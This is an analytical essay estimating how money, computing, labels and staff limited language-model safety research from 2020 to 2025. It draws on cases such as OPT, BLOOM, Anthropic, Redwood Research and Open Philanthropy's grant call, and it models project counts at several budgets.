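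Meta's team had 1,024 GPUs for three months, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the team's logbook. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. At that rate, three months cost about $5.5 million, close to Rethink Priorities' estimate of $6 million for all computing, including experiments. Rethink Priorities puts the core team at 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. At Cottier and colleagues' median staff cost, 11 people for three months would cost about $900,000, so the processors cost about six times as much as the staff.

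The staff were still essential. In two months of training, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the model's errors suddenly grew instead of shrinking, the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the weights.

A larger budget could make up for some missing skill. Rethink Priorities estimated that with about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to reproduce GPT-3. With about $10 million, four people with a combined two years of full-time experience with models of at least a billion parameters might manage it, because they could afford to waste processors and repeat failed runs. These are rough judgments from nine case studies and describe 2022, when the hardware and free software were better than in 2020.

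BLOOM, another open model of about GPT-3's size, used public money. The project began in early 2021 with talks between the AI company Hugging Face and the managers of Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer. In February they and other French researchers applied for 5 million hours of computing, according to BigScience, the collaboration that grew out of the talks. Training began on 11 March 2022, according to BigScience (2022). The model was complete in July, 17 months after the application. The final run took about a million GPU-hours, which would have cost $2.4 million at the rate in Meta's logbook.

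Much of the delay came from learning how to train such a model. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes several months spent on a 104-billion-parameter model that failed completely. The model used a 16-bit number format that cannot hold values above about 65,000, which made training unstable at that size. Engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia, who had trained an even larger model, also advised against the format. For BLOOM, the team switched to a less precise format with a far wider range, and training went fairly smoothly.

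Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people registered for the project and hundreds contributed directly. But Hugging Face needed more than half a dozen full-time employees to run the training, and Microsoft's engineers spent many weeks helping. A university with the same grant of computer time would have had to find people with that expertise.

Meta published some safety measurements with its model, OPT-175B. One test, CrowS-Pairs, checks whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a matching one that goes against the stereotype. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2, where a higher score means more bias. OPT-175B was better at recognizing hate speech, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's API might add safety controls to GPT-3, in which case they had not tested the original model. Researchers with OPT-175B's weights could test it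 without going through an API.

BLOOM is weaker evidence about safety research. Phang and colleagues wrote that BigScience gave little or no attention to technical alignment, though BLOOM's license took possible harms into account. Still, publishing the weights made a large model much cheaper to use. Rethink Priorities estimated that BLOOM could produce 150 million words in a day for $240, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Setting it up would take a very good computer-science graduate about three months.

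### Anthropic's first $124 million

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million, about three times what effective-altruist donors gave to all AI safety work in 2019. The investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. They were buying part of a company, so donation totals don't include this money.

The company's first two safety papers came out that December, about seven months after it announced the money. Askell and colleagues tested how safety measures affected models of different sizes, and Elhage and colleagues studied the internal workings of very small models. The company had started work before the announcement, so the actual delay was longer.

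Computing accounts for only part of this speed. The largest model that Askell and colleagues used had 52 billion parameters, and training it on 400 billion tokens took about 1,440 petaflop/s-days. At the two GPT-3 prices, that is $1.8 million to $4.8 million, or at most 4% of the money raised, though experiments would have added to the cost. The company also had people with relevant experience. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counts two named founders and at least nine colleagues. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3, interpretability and learning from human preferences.

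Some of Anthropic's early research probably replaced research that those people would have done at OpenAI. Eleven people was a large number for such a small field, although some of them had other jobs. But OpenAI later published WebGPT and InstructGPT without them. Anthropic had about 40 staff by its next funding round, in 2022, despite the shortage of engineers that Jones had complained about. Together, the two companies very likely did more safety research than OpenAI would have done alone.

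### Redwood Research's first project

Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had ten staff in October 2021 and wanted to do alignment work that would not have happened elsewhere. Its board included Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy funded it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it about $1.3 million in 2022.

*Redwood Research's current project* describes the laboratory's first language-model project, which was already under way that autumn. One model continued fiction, and a second, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* reports that the project used EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, 4,300 fan-fiction stories, a dozen researchers and thousands of dollars of computing. A dozen people for a year would cost about $4 million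 at Cottier and colleagues' median. Redwood may have paid much less, but staff were clearly the main expense, the reverse of the pattern at Meta.

The researchers wanted to know whether adversarial training could make the classifier extremely reliable. In this method, people look for passages that fool the classifier, and researchers then train it on those passages. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported that this increased the time contractors needed to find another failure from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The team had hoped for a system that practically never failed, and Ziegler later acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that it had fallen well short.

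The paper was out by August 2022, less than a year after Redwood reported having ten staff. That month, Filan (2022) interviewed the project's leader in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Ziegler had been an engineer on OpenAI's alignment team and the first author of its 2019 paper on human feedback. Like Anthropic, Redwood began with someone who had learned to do this work at OpenAI.

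### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited anyone, in or out of a university, to propose alignment research on large neural networks. The call, whose introduction Beckstead and Bergal wrote, offered up to $1 million over two years for work in four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as models that exploit faults in their reward
- getting useful human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge
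- interpretability, especially methods that would work on larger models
- making AI truthful and honest without making it less capable

The funder pointed applicants to GPT-2 and GPT-J as models they could download, and offered to pay for fine-tuning through OpenAI's API. It could not have offered GPT-J or the fine-tuning a year earlier.

Applicants had until 10 January 2022, and Open Philanthropy made the awards in April, six months after the call. Its grants page, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, lists a total of $15,700,072, updated in March 2024. An earlier version listed $14,459,002. Over two years, the current total comes to nearly $8 million a year, compared with perhaps a few million spent on language-model safety in 2019, though some of the grants may have gone to research on other kinds of neural network.

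The current page names 23 recipients, for an average of about $680,000 each. Nearly all worked at universities, and many were well-known researchers on language or machine learning. Some had already worked on AI safety. The grant gave the others a reason to start, and they could supervise students immediately. Open Philanthropy therefore got supervisors much faster than it could have by training them, unless the professors simply relabeled work they had already planned.

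It is hard to tell how much new research followed. Samuel Bowman of New York University received a grant to work on human feedback. By about November 2022, seven months after the awards, his group was working on an artificial version of the sandwiching experiments that Cotra had proposed, though another funder may have paid for that work. David Bau of Northeastern University, who had an interpretability grant, soon received another $562,128 to study large language models. Open Philanthropy presumably liked the first project or its prospects, but two recipients out of 23 are too few to judge the program.

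Open Philanthropy also supported the Fund for Alignment Research, a nonprofit, in October 2021, and later gave it $463,693 over 18 months for projects led by Ethan Perez on misalignment in language models. Perez was an author of Scheurer and colleagues' 2022 paper on written feedback, which Open Philanthropy partly funded. If the October 2021 grant contributed to the paper, this was one of the quicker cases of funding leading to research. Perez already had experience with language models and a link to New York University.

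### Training programs

Several programs that started in late 2021 or later tried to produce new researchers. Redwood ran a machine-learning bootcamp, MLAB, and MATS paired newcomers with experienced mentors. Conjecture hosted a MATS group in London in 2022, for which Open Philanthropy paid about $457,000. Conjecture also ran its own incubator, Refine.

By 2023 the programs had more good applicants than places. The founder of one new safety organization believed that many rejected applicants could have contributed, and that some MATS graduates who deserved jobs were struggling to find them. These are the impressions of one employer, who wanted donors to support more organizations, but they are consistent with earlier accounts of people waiting for jobs and supervisors.

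Counting graduates who went on to publish or find work in the field would overstate what the programs achieved, because the programs chose promising people, some of whom would have become researchers anyway. A better test would compare graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### How fast money turned into research

The table compares the delays. The starting dates are not strictly comparable, because some groups were already working when their money or computing became public knowledge.

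| Group | Money or computing | Start | First safety result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Free TPUs and GPUs | July 2020 | An essay, by July 2021 | Up to 12 months |
| Meta's OPT team | About $6 million of computing | Late 2021 | Bias and toxicity tests, May 2022 | About 6 months |
| BigScience | About $2.4 million of computing for the final run | February 2021 | None of this kind, but a finished model in July 2022 | 17 months to the model |
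| Anthropic | $124 million | May 2021 | Two papers, December 2021 | About 7 months |
| Redwood Research | At least $1.3 million | October 2021 | A paper, by August 2022 | Under 10 months |
| Open Philanthropy's call | $15.7 million | April 2022 | Work under way in Bowman's group, about November 2022 | About 7 months, if the grant paid for it |

Groups that had experienced researchers and could pay them tended to produce safety research within a year. EleutherAI had free computing but paid no salaries, and it produced useful models with little safety research of its own. That fits the view that people were a tighter limit than computing, although the volunteers had also chosen to spend most of their time building models.

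These cases can't separate the effect of money from that of growing interest in language models. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, just before most of the money did, and it impressed researchers as well as donors. Rethink Priorities thought publicity about GPT-3 sped up the building of similar models more than donated computing or free software did. One engineer told EleutherAI that they became interested in the group because they were annoyed at having no access to OpenAI's API, and that taking part led them to think seriously about AI safety for the first time. If the same sums had arrived in early 2019, fewer people would have wanted to do the work, and they would have had only GPT-2 to study.

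The cases are also unusual because every group had well-connected founders, an established institution behind it or a lucky offer of computing power. A group without such advantages that received money and published nothing would be much harder to find. The table therefore probably makes money look more effective than it was on average.

### When grantmakers ran short

Donations kept growing in 2022, when Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety. A new donor, the FTX Future Fund, gave the field at least $20 million between February and June. Its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, also led Anthropic's second funding round. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and some recipients had to return their grants.

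ChatGPT appeared in the same month and drew many more people to the field. For several years, grantmakers had told one grant-funded alignment researcher that they could fund every project they found promising and still have money left. By the middle of 2023, the researcher reported that this had reversed within a month or two, and grantmakers now had more good applications than money. The researcher concluded that donors had less reason to pay for recruiting and training beginners when they could not support all the capable people who had already applied.

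The report relied mostly on conversations, and its author was not a grantmaker and did not know whether the shortage would last. But other evidence supported it. The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, and the founder who wanted more organizations guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as jobs. The founder also answered the objection that the field had too few mentors to grow, arguing that many potential mentors held well-paid jobs at large laboratories and had little reason to teach newcomers. New organizations, the founder argued, would let less experienced people learn to lead, even if they made mistakes at first.

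Between 2020 and 2023, FTX's money disappeared, and training programs and ChatGPT brought in more applicants, so a shortage of money in 2023 does not mean there was one in 2020. If anything, grantmakers' earlier trouble spending the money they had is evidence that money was not the main limit then.

Funding had risen sharply again by 2025, when Open Philanthropy's $409 million for AI safety was more than five times its 2022 total. Yet the people MATS interviewed late that year said supervisors were still scarce, even at organizations that had money to hire.

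## What a larger budget could have bought

Suppose a donor had decided in July 2020, a month after OpenAI launched the GPT-3 interface, to pay for much more research on the safety of language models. By the end of 2021, the money could have produced only as many projects as the scarcest input allowed:

projects = min(C / c, L / l, S / s, A).

C, L and S are the computing, labels and years of qualified staff time that the donor can get, and c, l and s are the amounts that one project needs. A is the number of projects for which researchers can get a suitable model. The function min returns the smallest of the four values.

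This formula is too strict, because researchers can partly replace one input with another. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, also tried best-of-n sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. A group that couldn't afford 320 GPU-days of training could have used it instead, but only as a substitute for mild training. Choosing the best of N summaries moves a model's output away from its starting point by a KL of

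log N − (N − 1) / N,

which is 3.2 for 64 summaries. OpenAI's larger RLHF model had moved by 14. To move that far by picking the best summary, a group would have needed about 3 million summaries of each post. Equally good summaries might not have required moving that far, but the cost rises very quickly.

### The price of one human-feedback project

OpenAI's summarization project is the best basis for a cost estimate, because its paper reports most of the quantities needed. The table gives the estimated cost of a similar project on a model with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

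| Item | Calculation | Cost | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 people for a year at $250,000 each | $1,000,000 | Both numbers assumed |
| Computing | 320 GPU-days at $3 per GPU-hour, times 10 for experiments | $230,000 | GPU-days from Stiennon and colleagues; price and multiple assumed |
| Labels | 64,832 comparisons at 4 minutes each and $20 an hour | $86,000 | Comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues; time and wage assumed |
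| Total | | about $1.3 million | Calculated |

Staff make up about three-quarters of the total. OpenAI's team was larger than four. The paper lists its first four authors in random order, along with two more people who worked full-time for most of the project and Paul Christiano as team lead. But from September 2020, an outside group would have had a published method to copy. Stiennon and colleagues also thought a simpler approach could probably reproduce their results, because they had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to label.

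The $250,000 includes taxes and benefits. Cottier and colleagues put base salaries at leading laboratories at $140,000 to $160,000 and add 25% to 40% for taxes and benefits, for a total of about $200,000. Including company shares raises their median to $330,000. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, so it would have had to pay higher salaries or hire people who would accept less. These figures come from general industry pay data and don't describe 2020 in particular. One grant from the period suggests that some people cost less. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI alignment projects 2022* records $175,000 for a former program officer at the foundation to write about AI risk and propose experiments. If that paid for one year, it was 30% below the assumed $250,000.

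Hiring doctoral students would have cost even less. Four students at an assumed $80,000 each, including tuition and overheads, would have brought the whole project down to about $640,000. The 24 recipients on the May 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's list of awards from its call for proposals received a similar amount, about $690,000 on average. The call's limit of $1 million per proposal would have ruled out the $1.3 million version. However, four students would probably have needed more than a year, because they have courses to take and less experience.

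The best evidence on computing prices is from late 2020, when Amazon began renting out servers with eight A100 GPUs. Trader (2020), in *AWS Enables 4,000-GPU UltraClusters with New P4 A100 Instances*, reported a price of $32.77 an hour per server ($4.10 per GPU), or $11.57 per server with a three-year commitment. A one-year commitment cost $19.22 an hour per server ($2.40 per GPU), according to Neowin's *Amazon unveils the next generation of EC2 instances*. For a one-year project, the three-year commitment would have been more expensive, at $304,000 per server in total compared with $168,000. The assumed $3 per GPU-hour lies between the one-year price and the price without a commitment.

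That figure may be too high for the work done. Amazon said its A100 servers were 2.5 times as fast at deep learning as its V100 servers. If OpenAI's 320 GPU-days were on V100s, which is likely but not certain, the same run would have taken 128 A100-days and cost about $12,600 without a commitment. One server could have finished it in 16 days, and its 320 GB of memory was enough for the project's four models, which needed roughly 241 GB. From November 2020, a group could have rented a single machine for this work and avoided the difficulties of running a cluster.

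Multiplying by ten to cover experiments is probably generous too. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates (how far each training step adjusts the weights) for their reward models, and repeated the training with three to ten random starting points. They economized on reinforcement learning, the expensive part. They experimented only a little before choosing its learning rates, and only one of the six reinforcement learning models they list had 6.7 billion parameters. But they may not have listed failed runs, and a new team would have had more of them. Sharir and colleagues guessed that Google's whole T5 project cost about $10 million, roughly eight times their estimate for one run of the largest model.

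### A model to train

Until GPT-J came out in June 2021, an outside group had no open GPT-style model of this size. It could have used a smaller one, trained its own or waited.

Using the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 would have cut the computing bill to about $52,000, if the cost falls in proportion to size. The whole project would still have cost $1.14 million, only 14% less, because it would have needed the same people and labels. Google's T5-11B was larger than GPT-2 and also free, but using it would have required adapting the method to its different design.

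A large donor could have afforded to pretrain a new model. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI trained its models on 200 billion to 300 billion tokens. Training a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 140 petaflop/s-days, which would have cost $176,000 at Li's price and $460,000 at VentureBeat's. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developers use a median of 2.2 times the final run's computing over a whole project. Applying that multiple and adding two engineers for half a year at the assumed rate brings the total to between $640,000 and $1.3 million. The budgets below use $900,000. This would be a large extra cost for one project, but several groups could have shared the model.

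Waiting for GPT-J was free but slow, because it left only about six months for a project that takes a year.

The time needed to award grants makes this worse. At Open Philanthropy's pace of six months from call for proposals to awards, a donor who started in July 2020 would have paid the first grants in January 2021, leaving 12 months before the end of 2021. Any group that then spent half a year pretraining a model would have had to collect labels and build its software on GPT-2 in the meantime. The projects counted here might have finished a few months into 2022.

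### Seven projects and 28 people

A donor who spent $10 million on these projects alone could have funded seven, with some money left over. Those seven would have needed 28 qualified people. The whole technical safety field had roughly 50 to 100 people at the time, of whom perhaps 12 to 25 worked mainly on language models. To staff the projects, the donor would have had to more than double the language-model group within months.

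With $50 million, the same arithmetic gives 37 projects and 148 people. That is more people than the whole technical field had in 2020, and about half of McAleese's count for 2022.

Some of the 28 could have come from outside the field, since universities had many language researchers and software engineers could retrain. But each project needed at least one person who could lead it, and at the start of the period most people who had led an RLHF project on language worked at OpenAI. It is hard to say how many people a donor could have found, so the number of new hires in each case below is an assumption, and a different number would change the results a lot.

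### What $1 million could do

A million dollars was too little for a project at the assumed rate of pay. It could have gone further in universities, on studies like those that tested GPT-3 for bias and toxicity. An assumed price for one such study is $100,000:

- $80,000 for a doctoral student's year
- $5,000 for API credits
- $15,000 for labels and a little computing

At an assumed $60 per million tokens, a large toxicity test using 50 million tokens would have cost $3,000, so a budget of $5,000 would have left some room for mistakes. Groups that OpenAI had not given API access would have had to study GPT-2 or another open model instead.

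The money would have covered ten studies. In the central case, only six would have happened, because the donor could not have found ten professors who wanted to supervise a study and had a student free. In the low case, three would have happened. A donor who knew a suitable professor could instead have paid for one human-feedback project with four students and spent the rest on three small studies.

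The same million would have been most useful to a team that lacked only money for labels. It would have bought 11 more sets of comparisons as large as OpenAI's. But the teams in that position worked at companies that could have paid for the labels themselves.

### What $10 million could do

With $10 million, a donor could have paid for a shared 6.7-billion-parameter model and then as many projects as it could staff. In the central case, the donor hires 14 people. Two pretrain the model, and the other 12 carry out three projects, which cost about $4 million. Another $1.5 million goes to 15 small studies. Open Philanthropy funded 24 academics from its later call, but by then more people had become interested in large models.

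A shared labeling team would also have been useful. Two people who recruited, trained and checked labelers for every group would have cost an assumed $300,000 a year. On each project, they would have saved about $54,000 in salary if they took over all 430 hours that researchers might otherwise have spent supervising labelers. The team would have needed six projects a year to cover its cost. With three, it would have lost money but freed nearly eight months of a researcher's time, which was harder to replace than money. It could also have helped professors who had never managed labelers.

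The donor could have spent another $1 million on retraining ten engineers, at an assumed $100,000 each. Few of them would have contributed before the end of 2021. If g is the number of months needed to award the money and t the number needed for training, the time left in the period is

18 − g − t.

If the grant took six months and retraining took the 6 to 12 months that Cotra estimated, at most six months would have been left for research. Doctoral students take longer to train. Open Philanthropy's 2021 class of AI fellows included Collin Burns, who was interested in using language to control and interpret models and was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley. Someone who started that autumn had about four months before the end of 2021. Money for training would mostly have bought research in 2022 and later.

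All this comes to about $7.7 million, so $2.3 million is left over. The strict formula gives it no use on the three projects, because people are the limit. A looser one lets extra computing and labels make up for some of the missing people. One common version raises each input to the power of its share of the cost, which is about 0.76 for staff and 0.24 for computing and labels together. If the staff stay the same and the other two triple, output rises by a factor of

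3^0.24 ≈ 1.3.

An extra $1.9 million would have raised the number of projects from three to almost four. That is about $2.1 million for each added project, compared with $1.3 million for a project with its own staff. The leftover money would therefore have done some good, but less than the first few million.

The donor finds six people and completes one project in the low case. With the 26 people it finds in the high case, it completes six projects rather than seven because the shared model uses some of the money.

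### What $50 million could do

The main new possibility at $50 million was an open model as large as GPT-3. The final training run would have cost $4.6 million to $12 million, and failed runs and experiments would have added to that. Cottier and colleagues note that Meta's team put the total cost of its GPT-3-sized model at about twice that of the main run, and that BLOOM's final run used only 37% of the project's energy. Multiplying the cost of the final run by the same 2.2 and adding ten engineers for a year at $250,000 each gives a total of $13 million to $29 million. The central figure of $20 million is an assumption. The experiments would also have produced the smaller shared model at no extra cost.

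The benefits would have arrived late. If the grant took six months and the work took between six months (as at Meta) and 17 months (as at BigScience), the model would have been ready between July 2021 and June 2022. At best, that is ten months before Meta released its model, and possibly no earlier. The GPU shortage that delayed EleutherAI makes the later date more likely.

During those ten months the model could have been valuable, especially for interpretability. Rethink Priorities later estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run such a model, far more than could build one. But changing its behavior by fine-tuning would have taken about nine of Amazon's A100 servers, which together cost $295 an hour, or $212,000 a month. Most university groups would have needed another grant for that.

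The ten engineers would also have come from the same small group of people as everyone else. In the central case, the donor hires 30 people. Ten build the large model and the other 20 complete five projects. If the donor finds only 14 people, there would be a good reason to skip the model. Building it would leave four people, enough for one project, which is no more than in the low case with $10 million.

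The table gives the results for all three budgets. The numbers of people and small studies are assumptions, except where the budget is too small to cover them. The number of projects and the unspent money are calculated from those numbers. Students and trainees don't count as hires.

| Budget | Case | People hired | Human-feedback projects | Small studies | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Low | 0 | 0 | 3 | $0.7 million |
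| | Central | 0 | 0 | 6 | $0.4 million |
| | High | 0 | 0 | 10 | None |
| $10 million | Low | 6 | 1 | 5 | $6.8 million |
| | Central | 14 | 3 | 15 | $2.3 million |
| | High | 26 | 6 | 11 | $0.1 million |
| $50 million | Low | 14 | 1 | 10 | $25.7 million |
| | Central | 30 | 5 | 30 | $16.1 million |
| | High | 58 | 12 | 60 | $0.9 million |

The $10 million budget also pays to retrain 5 engineers in the low case, 10 in the central case and none in the high case. The $50 million budget pays to retrain 20, 40 and 70, respectively. Both budgets cover the labeling team in the central case, but only the $50 million budget covers it in the high case.

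With five times as much money, the central estimate rises only from three projects to five, mainly because a bigger budget doesn't create many more people who can lead or staff a project within 18 months. The extra money could have paid for many more small studies, because universities already had the students and professors to do them.

### The assumption that matters most

The table starts from a baseline of seven projects for $10 million and changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the shared model and the small studies. Except in the first row, it assumes that the donor can hire as many people as it can pay for.

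| Assumption | Range | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people available | 4 to 28 | 1 to 7 |
| People needed per project | 7 to 2 | 4 to 12 |
| Cost of a person for a year | $330,000 to $200,000 | 6 to 8 |
| Total computing as a multiple of the final run | 20 to 2 | 6 to 8 |
| Price of a GPU-hour | $4.10 to $1.50 | 7 to 8 |
| Labels for one project | $173,000 to $43,000 | 7 |

The number of available people affects the result most, followed by the number each project needs. This is partly because so little is known about how many people were available that the estimate covers a wide range. A fairer test changes each assumption by the same proportion, and the result still depends mostly on staff. Halving the available people from 28 to 14 leaves enough for three projects, and doubling the cost of each person to $500,000 leaves enough money for four. Doubling the price of computing or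 labels leaves enough for six or seven.

The calculation can also give the budget at which more money stops helping. With P qualified people and four to a project, the most a donor can usefully spend on these projects is

(P / 4) × $1.3 million.

For 12 people, that is about $4 million. Below that amount, money is the limit, and each extra $1.3 million buys another project. Once a donor has spent that much, they have to find new people or pay for something else. So both money and people could have been in short supply during this period, for different donors or in different years.

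By contrast, Rethink Priorities concluded that access to computing was the main obstacle for groups that wanted to build a very large model like GPT-3. Of the $20 million assumed for such a model, $2.5 million is for engineers and almost all the rest is for computing.

### Whether the extra work would have been worth having

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still doubt that the money would have achieved much. New teams might have repeated OpenAI's labeling mistake of 2019. Better teams might have produced results that companies were about to get anyway. Two discounts allow for this:

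added research = N × q × (1 − d).

N is the number of projects, q is their average quality compared with OpenAI's summarization project, and d is the share that would have happened without the money. If q is 0.6 and d is 0.5, both of which are guesses, the three projects in the central $10 million case add the equivalent of 0.9 of a project. With the shared model, they cost about $4.9 million, or $5.4 million for each project's worth of new research.

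| View | q | d | Projects added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | $22 million |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | $5.4 million |
| Optimistic | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.8 | $2.7 million |

The sceptical figures seem too low for projects that someone had already specified. One such project was the comparison with training on human-written summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues left out because of its cost. It would have shown whether the gains came from RLHF or just from paying people to produce good data. The researchers also tested few outside models because their budget for labelers to evaluate them was limited. An outside team could have repeated the whole project using the simpler plan that the researchers recommended. Companies have little reason to pay for a repeat of their own published work, so d would probably have been low for these projects. The projects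 also needed less originality than a new research direction, which should have made it easier for a new team to do them well.

The sceptic has a stronger case against the less specific grants. If a donor had offered professors money for "alignment" in 2020, some would have relabeled existing plans, and few had read enough about the subject to pick a good problem. By March 2021, Cotra had only begun to describe one kind of project in detail. A donor with $10 million in July 2020 would first have had to write that description or find someone who could, and the people best able to write it were also the ones who could lead the projects.

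Hiring would also have drawn some people away from other safety work. If half of the 14 people in the central $10 million case had come from the existing field, other safety work would have lost seven of the field's 50 to 100 technical researchers, some of whom might have been doing something more useful. Hiring language researchers and engineers from outside the field would have avoided most of that loss, though they would have needed more help at the start.

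The argument that it would have happened anyway is most convincing for the large open model, since Meta and BigScience each built one soon afterwards without the donor's money. In the central case, the model takes $20 million of the $34 million that the donor manages to spend, and is available at most ten months earlier than those were. Unless the donor expected those months to matter a great deal, the shared model of 6.7 billion parameters would have been a much better purchase. It would have cost less than a twentieth as much and could have been ready by the middle of 2021, although GPT-J, which was nearly as large, came out in June of that year.

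### The same project at 2025 prices

Computing and labels are now an even smaller part of the bill. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) lists a 33% cut in the price of renting the same A100 server without a commitment. If the 2020 price still applied until then, each GPU now costs about $2.74 an hour. The project's computing, including the tenfold allowance for experiments, would cost about $84,000, again assuming that OpenAI used V100s. AI labels would add about $3,900.

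Four people at $250,000 each would then account for 92% of the cost. If coding agents let two people do the work of four, that would save $500,000, almost six times the computing bill.
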